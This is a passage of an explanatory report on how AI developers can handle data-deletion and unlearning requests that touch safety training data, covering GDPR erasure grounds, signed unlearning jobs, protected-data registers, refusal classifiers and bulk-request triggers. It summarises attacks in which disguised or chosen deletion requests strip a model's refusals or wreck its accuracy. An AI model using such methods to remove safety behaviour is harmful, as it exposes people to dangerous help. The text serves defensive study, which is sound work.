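The requests are numerous and, as far as anyone has reported, legitimate. The platform received more than 18,000 within 48 hours of opening in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *A Compliance Wave Is Coming* (2026). By 25 August, less than four weeks after they had to start processing requests, brokers had deleted "tens of millions" of records, according to Grande's *Calif. Data Broker Tool Sign-Ups Hit 500K As Deletions Begin* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports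 over 550,000 sign-ups and more than 650 registered brokers at the start of October. At least 100 brokers had deleted information about 70% of the consumers.

Running a chatbot does not in itself make a developer a data broker, so most AI developers will not receive these lists. The platform's treatment of uncertain matches is still a useful example for them. If one identifier belongs to several people in a broker's records, the broker must stop selling information about all of them instead of deleting it. A developer that cannot tell whose data a request concerns could likewise take a step that is easy to reverse, such as filtering the disputed details from the model's answers or holding the record back from the next training run, and leave the current weights alone until it knows more.

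### Whose data, and which right

The guidelines that UODO publishes separate doubts about a person from an inability to find their data. In the second case the company should tell the requester, who can then supply something that identifies the records. This will happen often with safety training data. A company may have turned a user's conversation into a training example after removing the name and account number, and then neither side can easily show where it came from. (Whether a particular text was in the training set at all is a separate, technical problem.)

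If the company does find the data, the GDPR still requires erasure only on certain grounds. Article 17(1) has six:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal ground for using the data.
- The person objects to the use, and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds. An objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing.
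- The company used the data unlawfully.
- Another EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

Under Article 17(3) of the GDPR, the company can keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics. The research exception applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Erasing one refusal example out of 100,000 would hardly meet that test.

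The right to delete has no exception for keeping a product safe. If a person objects to the use of their data, a company could argue that teaching a model to refuse help with weapons is a "compelling" reason to keep the data. The company would have to show this, and it is unclear whether a regulator would agree. The argument is also available only if the company based its use of the data on legitimate interests or a public task. If it relied on consent and the person withdraws it, the interests are not weighed, and the outcome depends on whether the company has another legal ground. The legal basis a company chooses when it collects safety data may therefore determine whether it can cite safety years later as a reason not to delete the data.

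It is still disputed whether the right to erasure in Article 17 extends to a model's weights. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, advises providers to use exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and lighter filters for everyday purposes. This makes sense for privacy, since it gives the company a record it can defend in an audit. But unlike the filters, these unlearning methods could also remove the model's refusals, so the company should decide separately whether a requester has a right to have a stored record erased and whether that right extends to the weights. Approving the erasure of a record should not automatically start an unlearning job.

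Contracts can create a right to deletion where privacy law gives none. A publisher may license text for a limited period, or a business customer may reserve the right to withdraw its training examples. The developer then has to read the contract and check that the employee who sent the request can act for the other party. A customer's user may also write directly to a developer that only processes data on the customer's behalf. Under California's rules, the developer must then either follow the customer's instructions for such requests or tell the user that it cannot act because it is a service provider.

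### Requests from inside the developer

An employee who starts an unlearning job doesn't fill in a privacy form, so none of these checks would catch a saboteur, a thief with an engineer's password or a faulty script. For these jobs, the company has to authenticate the instruction to start unlearning.

A digital signature can authenticate an engineer's unlearning request. The engineer's software computes a code from the exact contents of the request and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed those contents and that nobody has altered them since. The signed contents should include the forget set, the retain set, the model version, the method and its settings. If the signature covered only a reference number and a sentence of explanation, somebody could replace the forget set after a colleague had approved the request.

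People and automated jobs also need separate accounts. When a nightly script runs under an engineer's name, nobody can tell from the log whether the engineer or the script selected 5,000 refusals for deletion. With its own account, the script can also have much narrower permissions, following the principle of least privilege, under which each account can do only what its task requires. A script that handles users' requests might be able to erase stored conversations and queue a question for the privacy team, but have no access to safety training data or to the system that changes weights. Restricting accounts this way adds delays and administrative work, and somebody has to review permissions because they tend to accumulate as people change jobs.

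In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. It recommends signing the original version of each dataset and having whoever revises it sign the revision. The recommendation explicitly includes data for fine-tuning, alignment and training on human feedback, so it covers safety training data. The guidance also recommends recording changes in a signed, append-only ledger. It advises developers to check the database's certificate before a training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the database for changes.

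The agencies were mainly concerned with malicious or inaccurate data entering a dataset, but removing an example is also a revision, and the same ledger would record who removed it. However, gradient ascent and similar methods can change the weights using a forget set from a separate file, which leaves the original dataset untouched and its signature valid. A developer who adopts the guidance therefore has to sign unlearning jobs too.

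If the ledger stores the full text of each removed example, the company still has the data it promised to erase. Storing only a record number and a hash reduces the problem, though a hash of something guessable, such as a phone number, can still identify a person.

### A contractor who wants her refusals deleted

Suppose one of the twenty departing contractors, each of whom wrote 500 refusals, asks an AI company in the EU to delete "everything I wrote for you". Her work account is closed, but the company can verify her identity by checking her email address, contractor number and dates of work against its records. If she worked through an agency, the company may have only a number for her, and the agency would have to confirm that the number is hers.

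Her request covers several kinds of data:

| What the company holds | Her personal data? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Name, contact details and payment records | Yes | Delete, except what tax or accounting law requires the company to keep |
| The label that links her to the 500 refusals | Yes | Delete when the company no longer needs it |
| An example that she based on her own medical history | Yes, if it still identifies her | Delete or rewrite |
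| The other refusals, without the label | Probably not | Keep, unless a contract or copyright claim requires otherwise |

The label linking the refusals to the contractor may determine whether they are her personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Nowak* case that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected his knowledge and competence. By analogy, 500 refusals that the company can trace to the contractor, perhaps with a supervisor's marks for quality, could also be her personal data. Once the company has removed the label and can no longer trace them, a refusal to explain how to make a poison contains no information about her. The model would also normally have nothing to unlearn, since training uses the request and the answer, not the author's name.

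However, once the company removes the label, it can no longer find all the work of a contractor who turns out to have been careless. If she signed her revisions, as the 2025 guidance recommends, those signatures also identify her. The company may have good grounds to keep the signatures for security for some time, but it should be able to say what those grounds are and when they will end.

She might also claim the refusals as her own writing. Whether she holds the copyright depends on national law and on the contract she signed. Contracts for this kind of work commonly transfer the rights to the client. If hers did not, she may have a valid claim, which the company's lawyers should handle separately from privacy requests.

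Suppose that her contract did allow her to withdraw her work. She is who she says she is, the 500 refusals are hers, and the company has agreed to delete them. Depending on the wording, it might be able to commission replacements and leave her examples out of the next training run, without unlearning anything from the current model. But the company can't determine from her passport or her contract whether those refusals are a small part of what the model learned about poisons or nearly all of it.

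## Checking what a request would delete

After a company confirms a requester's identity and rights, it still has to find out whether the data named in the request were in the training set, and how much of the model's safety training data they make up.

### Whether the data were in the training set

*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured what can happen when a company doesn't check that the images it is asked to delete were in its training set. The paper tested two image classifiers, one that sorts pictures into 10 categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and one that sorts them into 1,000 (ImageNet). The attacker asks the company to unlearn 10 to 100 images that were not in the training set, and the company does so using gradient ascent. After a genuine request, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 87 or 88% of test images correctly. After a request from an attacker with full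 access to the model, its accuracy fell as low as 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The ImageNet model's accuracy fell to 0.4%.

Using a retain set didn't prevent the damage. Two variants of gradient ascent that use one still lowered accuracy on the retained images by 89 percentage points or more in the worst cases. Hiding which of these methods was used didn't help either, because a request prepared against one did almost the same damage under the others.

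The evidence is less clear for an attacker who can only query the model. The abstract gives an accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but the largest drop in the detailed results for test images is 38 points, which would leave accuracy near 50%. All these figures come from image classifiers and one family of unlearning methods, so they don't predict what would happen to a chat model.

The obvious defence is to compare each request with the training data. A company that doesn't keep its training images can store a short fingerprint of each one instead. It can't require an exact match, because an honest user may send a copy compressed by a phone, so it sets a maximum distance and rejects anything further away. Huang and colleagues tested six measures of distance: four kinds of image hash, one comparison of visual features, and a direct comparison of pixels, which requires the original images.

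Each measure's score is the chance that, by that measure, a random hostile image is further from the originals than a random honest copy is. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Most measures scored above 0.7 when the attacker made no effort to avoid detection. When the attacker did try to avoid it, scores often fell well below 0.5, which means the hostile images were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were. Any distance limit loose enough to accept the honest copies would then have accepted the hostile images too. The comparison of visual features had the worst scores against an attacker trying to avoid detection, although it did very well otherwise.

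Huang and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids having to set a limit. The company uses the request only to search its own training data, then unlearns the stored copy it finds, so nothing the requester sent reaches the model. The requester can still choose which genuine examples to name. Some choices do much more damage than others, and an honest user could make a very damaging one by bad luck. Among 3,000 random selections of ten training images, the worst left the model misclassifying 30.9% of the images it should have kept, compared with 3.8% after a normal selection.

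The same rule should work for text, and developers have probably kept their safety training data. But refusals are especially difficult because they are so repetitive. Song and colleagues collected 517 refusals from GPT-4o and found only 56 different wordings, while 509 refusals from Llama 3.2 3B had 345. If the training data are similar, a search for "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" could return thousands of records by dozens of contractors, so finding the sentence in the training set proves almost nothing about the requester. The company has to match the harmful prompt and the refusal together, and check who wrote that record.

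### Asking the model instead of the records

A company may not know what its model was trained on, because it bought the model from someone else or lost track of the data. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests membership inference, hashing and anomaly detection as possible defences against malicious deletion requests. A membership inference test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. In the simplest version, the tester computes the model's prediction error on the text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the error is below a threshold.

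But some text, such as a cliché, has a low error whether or not the model trained on that copy of it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which most tests on large language models did barely better than chance. It also cites a review that traced many of the apparent successes to badly matched test data. The members and non-members differed in date, source or style, and the tests picked up those differences.

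*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, found that training on individual documents had a real effect. For most documents, though, the tests' error rate at any useful threshold was too high to support an accusation in a single case. The tests worked better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when comparable posts from outside the training set were available. Works that appeared four to eight times in the training data also became testable, which is some help to a novelist whose book is all over the web but very little to a contractor whose refusal appeared once.

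*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can add text to the training data can also make the tests fail on purpose. For all these reasons, the company's own records are much better evidence than the model's behaviour. The number of copies also matters for the records, because erasing one copy of a document leaves any others in the next training run.

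### A register of protected data

If the records are in the training set, the company next needs to check whether they helped teach the model to refuse. It could keep a protected set, a register of data and behaviours that no deletion may affect without special approval. The design below for such a register is based on reasoning and has not been tested.

The data half of the register would list the identifier of every safety training example, the hazard it deals with, and whether it is a demonstration or a preference judgement. The behaviour half would list what the model must keep doing, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent. A company can check a forget set against the listed data before it changes the model, but it can check the listed behaviours only by testing the model afterwards.

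Matching by identifier is cheap and exact. It also answers the question that the departing contractor's passport and contract left open, namely how much of the model's training on a hazard her refusals make up. If *F* is the forget set and $P_h$ the protected examples about hazard *h*, the share that the deletion would remove is

$$s_h = \frac{|F \cap P_h|}{|P_h|}$$

Suppose 60 of her 500 refusals concern poisons. Deleting them removes 2% of the examples about poisons if the register lists 3,000, but 92% if it lists 65, even though the request is the same in both cases.

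Matching by identifier fails when a request arrives as plain text, or when somebody has copied an example into another dataset and given it a new number. The company can match by similarity instead. Software turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It then computes the cosine of the angle between each requested item's embedding and each protected example's, and flags the item if any cosine exceeds a set limit. Comparing 500 items with 100,000 protected examples takes 50 million calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

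A similarity check that flags only close matches will miss paraphrases, while a looser one will flag innocent people. For example, a user who deletes her chat history will often delete a few of the model's refusals with it. Those refusals are the model's output and may never have been training data. A similarity match therefore justifies looking up the record, but it is a poor reason to reject a request.

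The register should cover more than refusals. Safe partial answers, and descriptions of software flaws that help a model recognise similar flaws, may matter just as much. But each addition means more deletion requests need special approval, and if a company protects a tenth of its training data, its staff will soon be approving requests without reading them.

### A classifier for refusals

A register covers only the examples someone has listed. Song and colleagues built a classifier to detect refusals in any text. They started from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it on 4,811 safe answers to harmful prompts, including refusals, and 4,811 Wikipedia summaries. They trained a second version on the same data plus disguised refusals and COVID-19 items from a fake-news dataset, for a total of 9,622 examples in each class.

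They report recall, the percentage of harmful items that the classifier catches. The last column applies the second version's recall to a batch of 500 harmful items.

| What the items appeared to be | Recall, first version | Recall, second version | Missed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Personal data | 99.0% | 99.4% | 3 |
| More varied personal data | 87.2% | 90.4% | 48 |
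| Fake news | 71.5% | 84.7% | 77 |
| Copyrighted text | 70.1% | 89.2% | 54 |

In the worst case, the classifier misses 77 harmful items, and 50 were enough to raise harmfulness roughly fivefold in the same group's attack experiments. A company can do better by judging the request as a whole. If the classifier flags 423 of 500 items, the company shouldn't unlearn the other 77 either. If misses were independent, the classifier would miss every item in a request with three harmful items only 0.4% of the time (0.153 cubed). They probably aren't, because items with the same disguise are likely to fool the classifier together. Judging whole requests also stops helping if the items arrive one at a time from different accounts.

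The classifier did better with GPT-4o's refusals, where recall was at least 97.7%. The few items it missed raised GPT-4o's harmfulness score from 7.7 to 8.7, while in the experiments without the classifier the score rose as high as 17.0. Song and colleagues attribute the better recall to GPT-4o's uniform wording. If they are right, a model that explains its refusals at length or gives partial help would be harder to protect.

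Training and test items came from different sources, so the second version was never trained on the kind of content it was tested on. However, the group disguised both sets with the same procedure, and a different disguise could well lower the recall.

Song and colleagues report no false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the classifier flags by mistake, which matters to a company at least as much as recall. If 2,000 requests arrived each day (about what OpenAI received in 2024), each with one item, and one in 10,000 were hostile, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 20 innocent requests a day. It would catch a hostile one roughly every six days, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The real rate could be much lower or higher. Wikipedia summaries and news items are easy to tell from refusals, but an email that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't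 make Thursday" may not be. A developer could measure the rate on its own past requests before relying on the classifier.

### Who writes the forget set

Much of this checking is necessary only because the requester supplies the text. Most research on unlearning assumes this arrangement, and *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its problems. The user has to send the company the information she wants forgotten, which somebody could intercept or mishandle. The company receives text that is hard to audit and may contain other people's data.

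In their design, called MAGE, the user supplies only a name, perhaps with a short description to avoid confusion, and the provider does the rest:

1. It asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the names and events in the answers. An item's score is the fraction of answers that mention it. In the experiments on famous people, the provider keeps items that score at least 0.2 and treats the others as noise.
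2. It asks about each of these items in connection with the person, and keeps the new items that score highly enough. The result is a network of what the model associates with the person.
3. From linked pairs in the network, the model writes questions to which the person is the answer. For Taylor Swift, one of them asks who released "Blank Space" in 2014. These questions and answers are the forget set.
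4. It also writes questions about neighbouring items to which the answer is somebody else, such as Ed Sheeran. These show the model what to keep.

The provider doesn't need access to the original training data. Li and colleagues tested the design on Llama 2 7B with facts about famous people, and measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. With NPO as the unlearning method, the overlap fell from 0.68 to 0.33. It fell to 0.37 with a forget set that other researchers had built from Wikipedia with GPT-4o's help, so the model's own memory was at least as good a source for the forget set.

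The side effects were larger than the paper's claim of preserved usefulness suggests. Under NPO, the score for neighbouring facts fell from 0.69 to 0.40, and the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Using the forget set from Wikipedia gave a similarly low TriviaQA score, so the drop is probably due to NPO and not to how the provider builds the set. Plain gradient ascent did less damage but also made the model forget less.

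The main safety advantage is that a stranger can no longer type refusals into the forget set. The main experiments don't test this, since they include neither refusals nor hostile requests. A requester could also name something other than a person, such as a class of weapon, so the provider would have to accept only the names of people whose identity it has checked. Some models also decline to discuss private individuals, and they might answer the provider's questions with refusals, which the provider would have to keep out of the forget set.

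The design suits people whom the model can describe. A contractor who wrote 500 refusals has left no biographical information in the model, so asking it about her would turn up nothing. Because her request concerns particular records, the company should look up the stored examples by their identifiers. In both cases the company assembles the forget set.

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) argues that turning a request into a forget set, the specific data to be unlearned, is part of unlearning, because people ask for the removal of a book or a behaviour while the method needs particular passages. In its experiments, the same forget set affected a model's abilities differently under three unlearning methods. A reviewer who doesn't know the method therefore can't fully judge how a deletion would change the model.

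### What the content of a request cannot reveal

Ordinary filters are a weak defence against deliberately disguised requests. In experiments by Song and colleagues, more than 96% of the disguised items passed filters meant to confirm that a request concerned personal data, fake news or copyrighted text. Such filters check whether an item contains something a person might properly want deleted, but not what else it contains.

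Matching deletion requests against stored training records would stop requests that contain invented text, but not every harmful request. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) reports harmful changes in image classifiers produced with forget sets that contained only genuine, unaltered training data, all of which would pass this check.

A deletion request can damage a model's refusals even if it has no hostile intent and contains no safety data. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) describes an experiment in which gradient ascent made a planted secret unrelated to safety harder to extract from a model, but also destroyed the model's refusals. This happened even though the procedure included a term for preserving safety, which had half the weight of the forgetting term in the default setting. NPO did less damage, but the model's refusals still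 moved further from those of a reference model that had received only the safety training.

A forget set can pass the membership check, match nothing in the register and contain no refusals, yet still make the model less safe once the company unlearns it. Content checks can catch requests that are obviously dangerous, but the others will show up only when someone tests the changed model.

### Accept, reject, narrow or replace

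A company can accept a request when it has found the records, the requester has a right to their deletion, and none of them match the protected set. It can reject a request to unlearn data that was never in the training set. Under the GDPR, it must then tell the requester why, normally within a month.

Many requests fall in between, and the company can often narrow them. If a contractor demands the deletion of all 500 examples she wrote, but is entitled to it only for the three that describe her own illness, the company shouldn't delete the other 497. It can also erase records without unlearning them from the current model.

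When a requester has a valid claim to have an example removed but the model's refusals depend on it, the company could replace the example. Suppose a user names a pharmacist in a small town and asks how to forge her signature on an opioid prescription, and the model declines. The pharmacist has a good claim to have her name removed. The company could write a new example with an invented pharmacist in an unnamed town, the same drug and the same refusal. Using it in place of the original in the next training run would keep the number of examples about forged prescriptions the same.

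Replacement might also protect the current model, to judge from the arithmetic of a single training step. With *g* again standing for the gradient of the error on an example, unlearning the old example *z* and training on the new one *z′* with the same step size changes the error on another refusal *b* by approximately

$$\eta\,(g_z - g_{z'}) \cdot g_b$$

The more similar the two examples are, the more their gradients cancel, and what remains should mostly concern the pharmacist's name and town. This argument applies to one small step. Over many steps, gradient ascent tends to diverge, so the cancellation may not last. A developer could test this by unlearning a few hundred refusals with and without replacements, then comparing how often the resulting models give harmful answers.

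Replacement also has legal limits. Removing a name isn't enough if the remaining details point to one person, as an unusual illness in a small town might. If the claim rests on copyright or a contract, a close paraphrase may also infringe the copyright or breach the contract. The company would then need a new example from a writer who has seen only a description of the hazard.

If the departing contractor's contract lets her withdraw all 500 refusals, and each replacement takes ten minutes to write, replacing them all would take about 83 hours. The company might reasonably skip replacing the 60 about poisons if the register lists 3,000 other refusals on that subject, and replace them first if it lists only five.

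## Deciding when requests count as bulk

To decide which deletion requests people should review closely, a company needs a rule for when a request, or a group of linked requests, counts as bulk. Simply counting records works badly for safety training data.

### Why a count of records is a poor trigger

Suppose a company's training corpus has 20 million records, 20,000 of which teach the model to refuse. A request to delete 5,000 of those 20,000 looks routine as a share of the corpus (0.025%), but it would remove 25% of the refusal data. If 1,000 accounts split the deletions evenly, each asks for five records, and no single request looks unusual.

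Changing the limit doesn't help much. A limit low enough to catch five records would flag almost anyone who clears out an old account. A limit of 6,000 records would allow the deletion of the 5,000 refusals but stop an authors' guild from withdrawing 8,000 novels.

The share of each category in the protected set that a request would remove is a better guide, but the company also has to add up the deletions over time. If $F_1$ to $F_t$ are all the forget sets since the company last tested and approved the model, and $P_h$ is again the protected examples about hazard *h*, as they stood on that date, the cumulative share is

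$$S_h = \frac{|(F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_t) \cap P_h|}{|P_h|}$$

The denominator has to stay fixed. If the company instead set a limit of 1% of the refusals remaining at the time of each request, a hundred requests that each removed 0.9% of the remainder would all pass, and together they would remove about 60% of the refusals. Resetting the total every January would be a similar mistake, because refusals deleted the year before would still be missing.

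With some invented limits, the possible triggers would work like this:

| Trigger | One request for 5,000 refusals | 1,000 accounts, five refusals each | Guild withdraws 8,000 novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6,000 records in one request | No | No | Yes |
| Over 1% of refusals in one request | Yes | No | No |
| Over 1% of refusals in total | Yes | Yes, at the 41st account | No |
| Over 50 linked requesters | No | Only if the company finds the links | Yes |

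The company can catch the 1,000 accounts through the cumulative total even if it doesn't know they are connected. Links between requesters are still worth looking for, because they can alert the company earlier and show which of the 40 requests already processed should be reviewed again. Accounts may share a payment card, a device or an agent, or send nearly identical text. The choice of records can be more revealing, since a thousand unconnected people would be unlikely to choose refusals about the same hazard with no two of them choosing the same refusal. But each of these signals can have an innocent explanation (families share devices, for example), and collecting more personal data to process a privacy request is awkward.

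A percentage limit makes most sense when the company leaves records out of its next training run, because the model will still learn to refuse from the remaining refusals. But unlearning by gradient ascent trains the model away from the examples in the forget set, however many similar examples the company keeps. The 50 examples that raised harmfulness fivefold in the KAIST experiments would be only 0.25% of the invented company's refusals. For changes to the current weights, the company therefore also needs a limit on the number of safety examples, probably a low one. It could choose that number by unlearning 10, 50 and 200 refusals from separate copies of its own model and measuring how often each copy gives harmful answers.

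Repeated small deletions can also damage general ability. Song and colleagues ran seven deletions in a row, using a method that subtracts a learned change from the weights. Each deletion covered 30 items, so none of the requests would have looked large. Llama's average on general benchmarks fell from 55.3 before any unlearning to as low as 18.5 afterwards.

The cumulative total will sometimes trigger a review when nobody has done anything wrong. If ordinary users' deletions remove 20 of the hypothetical company's refusals each month, the total reaches 1% after ten months. A review is reasonable at that point, because the examples are missing whether or not anyone removed them on purpose.

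### What requesters know when they choose

The best evidence that the choice of records can matter more than their number comes from Cianfarani and Cohen. They call a requester adaptive if it can see how earlier deletions changed the model before choosing the next, and nonadaptive if it fixes the whole list beforehand. A requester is collective if it can act on knowledge of the full training set, and individual if each person decides without knowing what else the set contains, as participants in an anonymous medical study would. The deletion budget, *k*, is the most deletions a requester may make.

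They first analyse a very simple learner, which memorises the right answer for every group of examples it has seen and guesses on the rest. Deleting 99 of a group's 100 records does no damage here, and deleting the last one costs the learner the whole group. To do the most damage, a requester has to pick the groups that are common in the world but have few enough records in the training set to fit within the budget. (Mathematically, this is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.)

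Suppose there are two equally common groups, and *k* is half the expected size of the training set. Each group has about an even chance of being small enough to delete completely. A collective requester knows which group is smaller and succeeds three times in four, while an individual requester has to guess and succeeds half the time. Knowing the data therefore raises the expected damage by half. Real models don't forget in this all-or-nothing way, but the example is still a good reason to monitor how much of each category is left.

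Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, then deleted 9,000 of them in nine rounds, retraining after each round. They averaged the results over four trials. When they chose pictures at random, the final accuracy was 83.2%. When they ranked the pictures by estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the most valuable first, it was 81.6%. When they also recalculated the estimates after every round, it fell to 62.7%. A rule based only on the number of records deleted would not distinguish these three cases.

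People with ordinary privacy motives would probably do less harm. Cianfarani and Cohen also simulated requesters who delete the pictures that the model classifies most confidently, or those that a membership test most easily exposes. With retraining, both groups did roughly as much damage as random deletion, and seeing the updated models made almost no difference.

The unlearning method also affected the results. With SCRUB, which trains the changed model to imitate the original except on the forget set, accuracy rose after the first round and then fell only slightly or not at all. It is unclear whether SCRUB would preserve a chat model's refusals equally well, because Cianfarani and Cohen measured accuracy at classifying images, using one model design and one dataset. They call their results a proof of concept. They also deleted 36% of the training data, far more than most groups of requesters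 could reach.

The definition of a collective requester is also hard to meet. A guild of romance novelists knows its own members' books but little about the rest of a training set, so it would fall well short of the worst case. An employee, or a contractor that supplied most of the safety data, would come much closer.

### Processing requests in batches

If a company collects deletion requests and processes them together every few weeks, a requester sees one change to the model instead of a change after every deletion. This makes it harder to tell which deletions had an effect and choose the next ones accordingly.

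Batching mostly protects against outsiders who don't have all the training data. In the experiment that reached 62.7%, the new values came from the training data as well as the changing model, so someone who had all the data could train a stand-in model and recalculate the values themselves. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that if the company retrains from scratch, a collective requester with unlimited computing power gains nothing from seeing the intermediate models, because the final model depends only on which records are gone.

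Feedback can also undermine the deletions themselves. Some unlearning methods come with a proof that the changed model is close to a retrained one, but the proof assumes that people's requests don't depend on the models the company has published. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) points out that people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them, and shows that the guarantee of SISA, which splits the training set into parts, can then fail. Batching doesn't fully fix this, since requests in the next batch can still depend on the model produced by the last one. The paper's remedy is to add carefully measured noise to what the company publishes, so that it reveals little about the random choices made in training.

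Batching can harm honest people. In an example by Cianfarani and Cohen, a company lets the public try a model, processes all deletion requests at once and then releases the weights for anyone to download. Bob checks the model, finds nothing about himself and doesn't ask for deletion. After the company removes other people's data, the model starts to repeat his, and it is too late for him to do anything. With a hosted model, he could at least join the next batch.

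A batch can also hide a harmful request among ordinary ones. When Song and colleagues mixed ten ordinary requests with each harmful one, harmfulness still rose 6.2-fold on average. A company that judged such a batch by its average content would find it about 91% harmless. It should instead count the protected examples in the whole batch and separately process the requests that touch them. The other requests can go ahead while somebody examines the difficult ones.

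The GDPR normally gives a company a month to act on a deletion request, which limits how long it can wait to collect requests into a batch. If batches closed monthly, a request that arrived just after one closed would leave almost no time for checks. Closing them about every two weeks would leave some time.

### Two further costs of many deletions

Each deletion from a model takes computation, and some requesters can increase the amount needed. Certified removal, an unlearning method for simple linear models, makes a quick approximate correction after each deletion and adds the correction's possible error to a running total. When the total passes a limit, the method retrains the model from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a correction.

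Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, studied an attacker who contributes training data designed to make that total grow quickly, and later asks for its deletion. Across four small datasets, the attack reduced the number of requests the system could handle before retraining by 67 to 94%. On one set of handwritten digits, the number fell from 132 to about 8. The planted data left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, so checking accuracy before the requests arrived would have given a company no warning. Marchant and colleagues also note that an attacker could control more users by creating fake accounts, which is another reason to look for links between accounts.

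These were linear models, and a method that always runs for a fixed number of steps can't be slowed down in this way. But a developer that deletes examples by going back to a saved model and repeating the last stage of training would have a simpler version of the problem. Processing ten requests separately would take ten training runs, even if all were honest, while processing them as a batch would take only one.

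Deleting one person's data can also expose the data of someone who made no request, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. (Aloni Cohen also co-authored the study of adaptive and collective requesters.) The paper's simplest example is a published median. Suppose five people earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros, so the median is 40,000. Alice, who earns the most, then has her entry deleted. If the publisher takes the lower of the two middle salaries as the new median, it is 30,000. Anyone who saw both medians has learned two people's salaries instead of one.

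The median example doesn't isolate the effect of deletion, because a median reveals somebody's exact value from the start. Cohen and colleagues construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with strong privacy for everybody. A small coalition then deletes its own records one at a time, and each deletion forces the algorithm to answer new questions about the remaining data. From the answers, the coalition can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of records it needs grows with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. Perfect retraining doesn't prevent this, because each retrained result gives the coalition new answers.

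This is a theoretical result about a purpose-built task, and it doesn't show that a chat model would leak in the same way. It does suggest that a company should track the number of records it deletes and also the number of model versions it publishes, which it can reduce by batching requests.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a stricter standard for deletion, under which someone who sees every update should learn no more about the remaining people than the original result and the deleted values would reveal. A published sum can meet this standard if the company subtracts each deleted value, but an exact median can't. Cohen and colleagues don't offer a way to meet it for a large language model.

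### Genuine mass requests and the law

Many people may have good reasons to ask for deletion at the same time. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, security researchers publish a way to identify particular people in a model's training data, and those people all then want to be removed. Members of an authors' guild may vote to withdraw their books together.

Current EU law gives a company little room to refuse such requests because of their number. Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, it may refuse or charge a fee for a request that is "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive". Privacy World's *European Court Rules on When First Access Requests May Be Excessive* (2026) notes that the GDPR doesn't define either term. Article 12(5) does mention repetition, but it means repeated requests from one person, so single requests from a thousand authors would not count as repetition.

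In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Brillen Rottler* that even a person's first request can be excessive if the company proves an abusive intention. According to HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, the person's intention matters more than the number of requests. The case concerned a DSAR, which is a request to see one's own data, but Article 12(5) of the GDPR also covers erasure requests, so the reasoning presumably applies to them too. Abusive intention would be hard to prove if a single account asks for five refusals to be deleted, but it might be possible to prove if a thousand accounts have one owner.

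The EU may change this rule through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* explains that the European Commission's proposal would make it easier for a company to show that a request is excessive, and that it refers specifically to abusive access requests. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. That version gives sending many identical or very similar requests solely to harm the company as one example of an abusive intention, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

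Neither version is law, so the existing Article 12(5) still applies. The Council's talks with the European Parliament will begin only when the Parliament has agreed a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The EU adopted the AI part of the same package separately in June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

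The Council's wording might not cover the most worrying requests. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime doesn't particularly want to harm the company that runs it. Contractors who withdraw their refusals during a pay dispute may want to hurt the company, but they also want their money, so harm would not be their sole intent.

A bulk trigger should therefore lead the company to examine the requests more closely, not to reject them. The company can erase the guild's stored files and leave the novels out of its next training run without waiting for the result. If the guild also has a right to have the books unlearned, the company could ask it for one list of members and titles, which is less work for both sides than 2,000 separate forms. The GDPR allows up to two extra months when the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, if the company explains the delay within the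 first month. The guild's request may need little more than a check of the list, because novels contain few refusals relevant to safety training, whereas the 5,000 refusals would need all the time the law allows.

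## Human review and sign-off

Once a trigger marks a set of deletions as bulk, people have to decide whether to carry them out, which takes both privacy and safety expertise. A privacy reviewer can tell what the law or a contract requires the company to delete, but probably not whether losing 60 refusals about poisons would matter. A safety reviewer can judge the refusals but may know nothing about Article 17, so it makes sense to give each reviewer a separate decision. The procedure below is a proposal and does not describe any company's practice.

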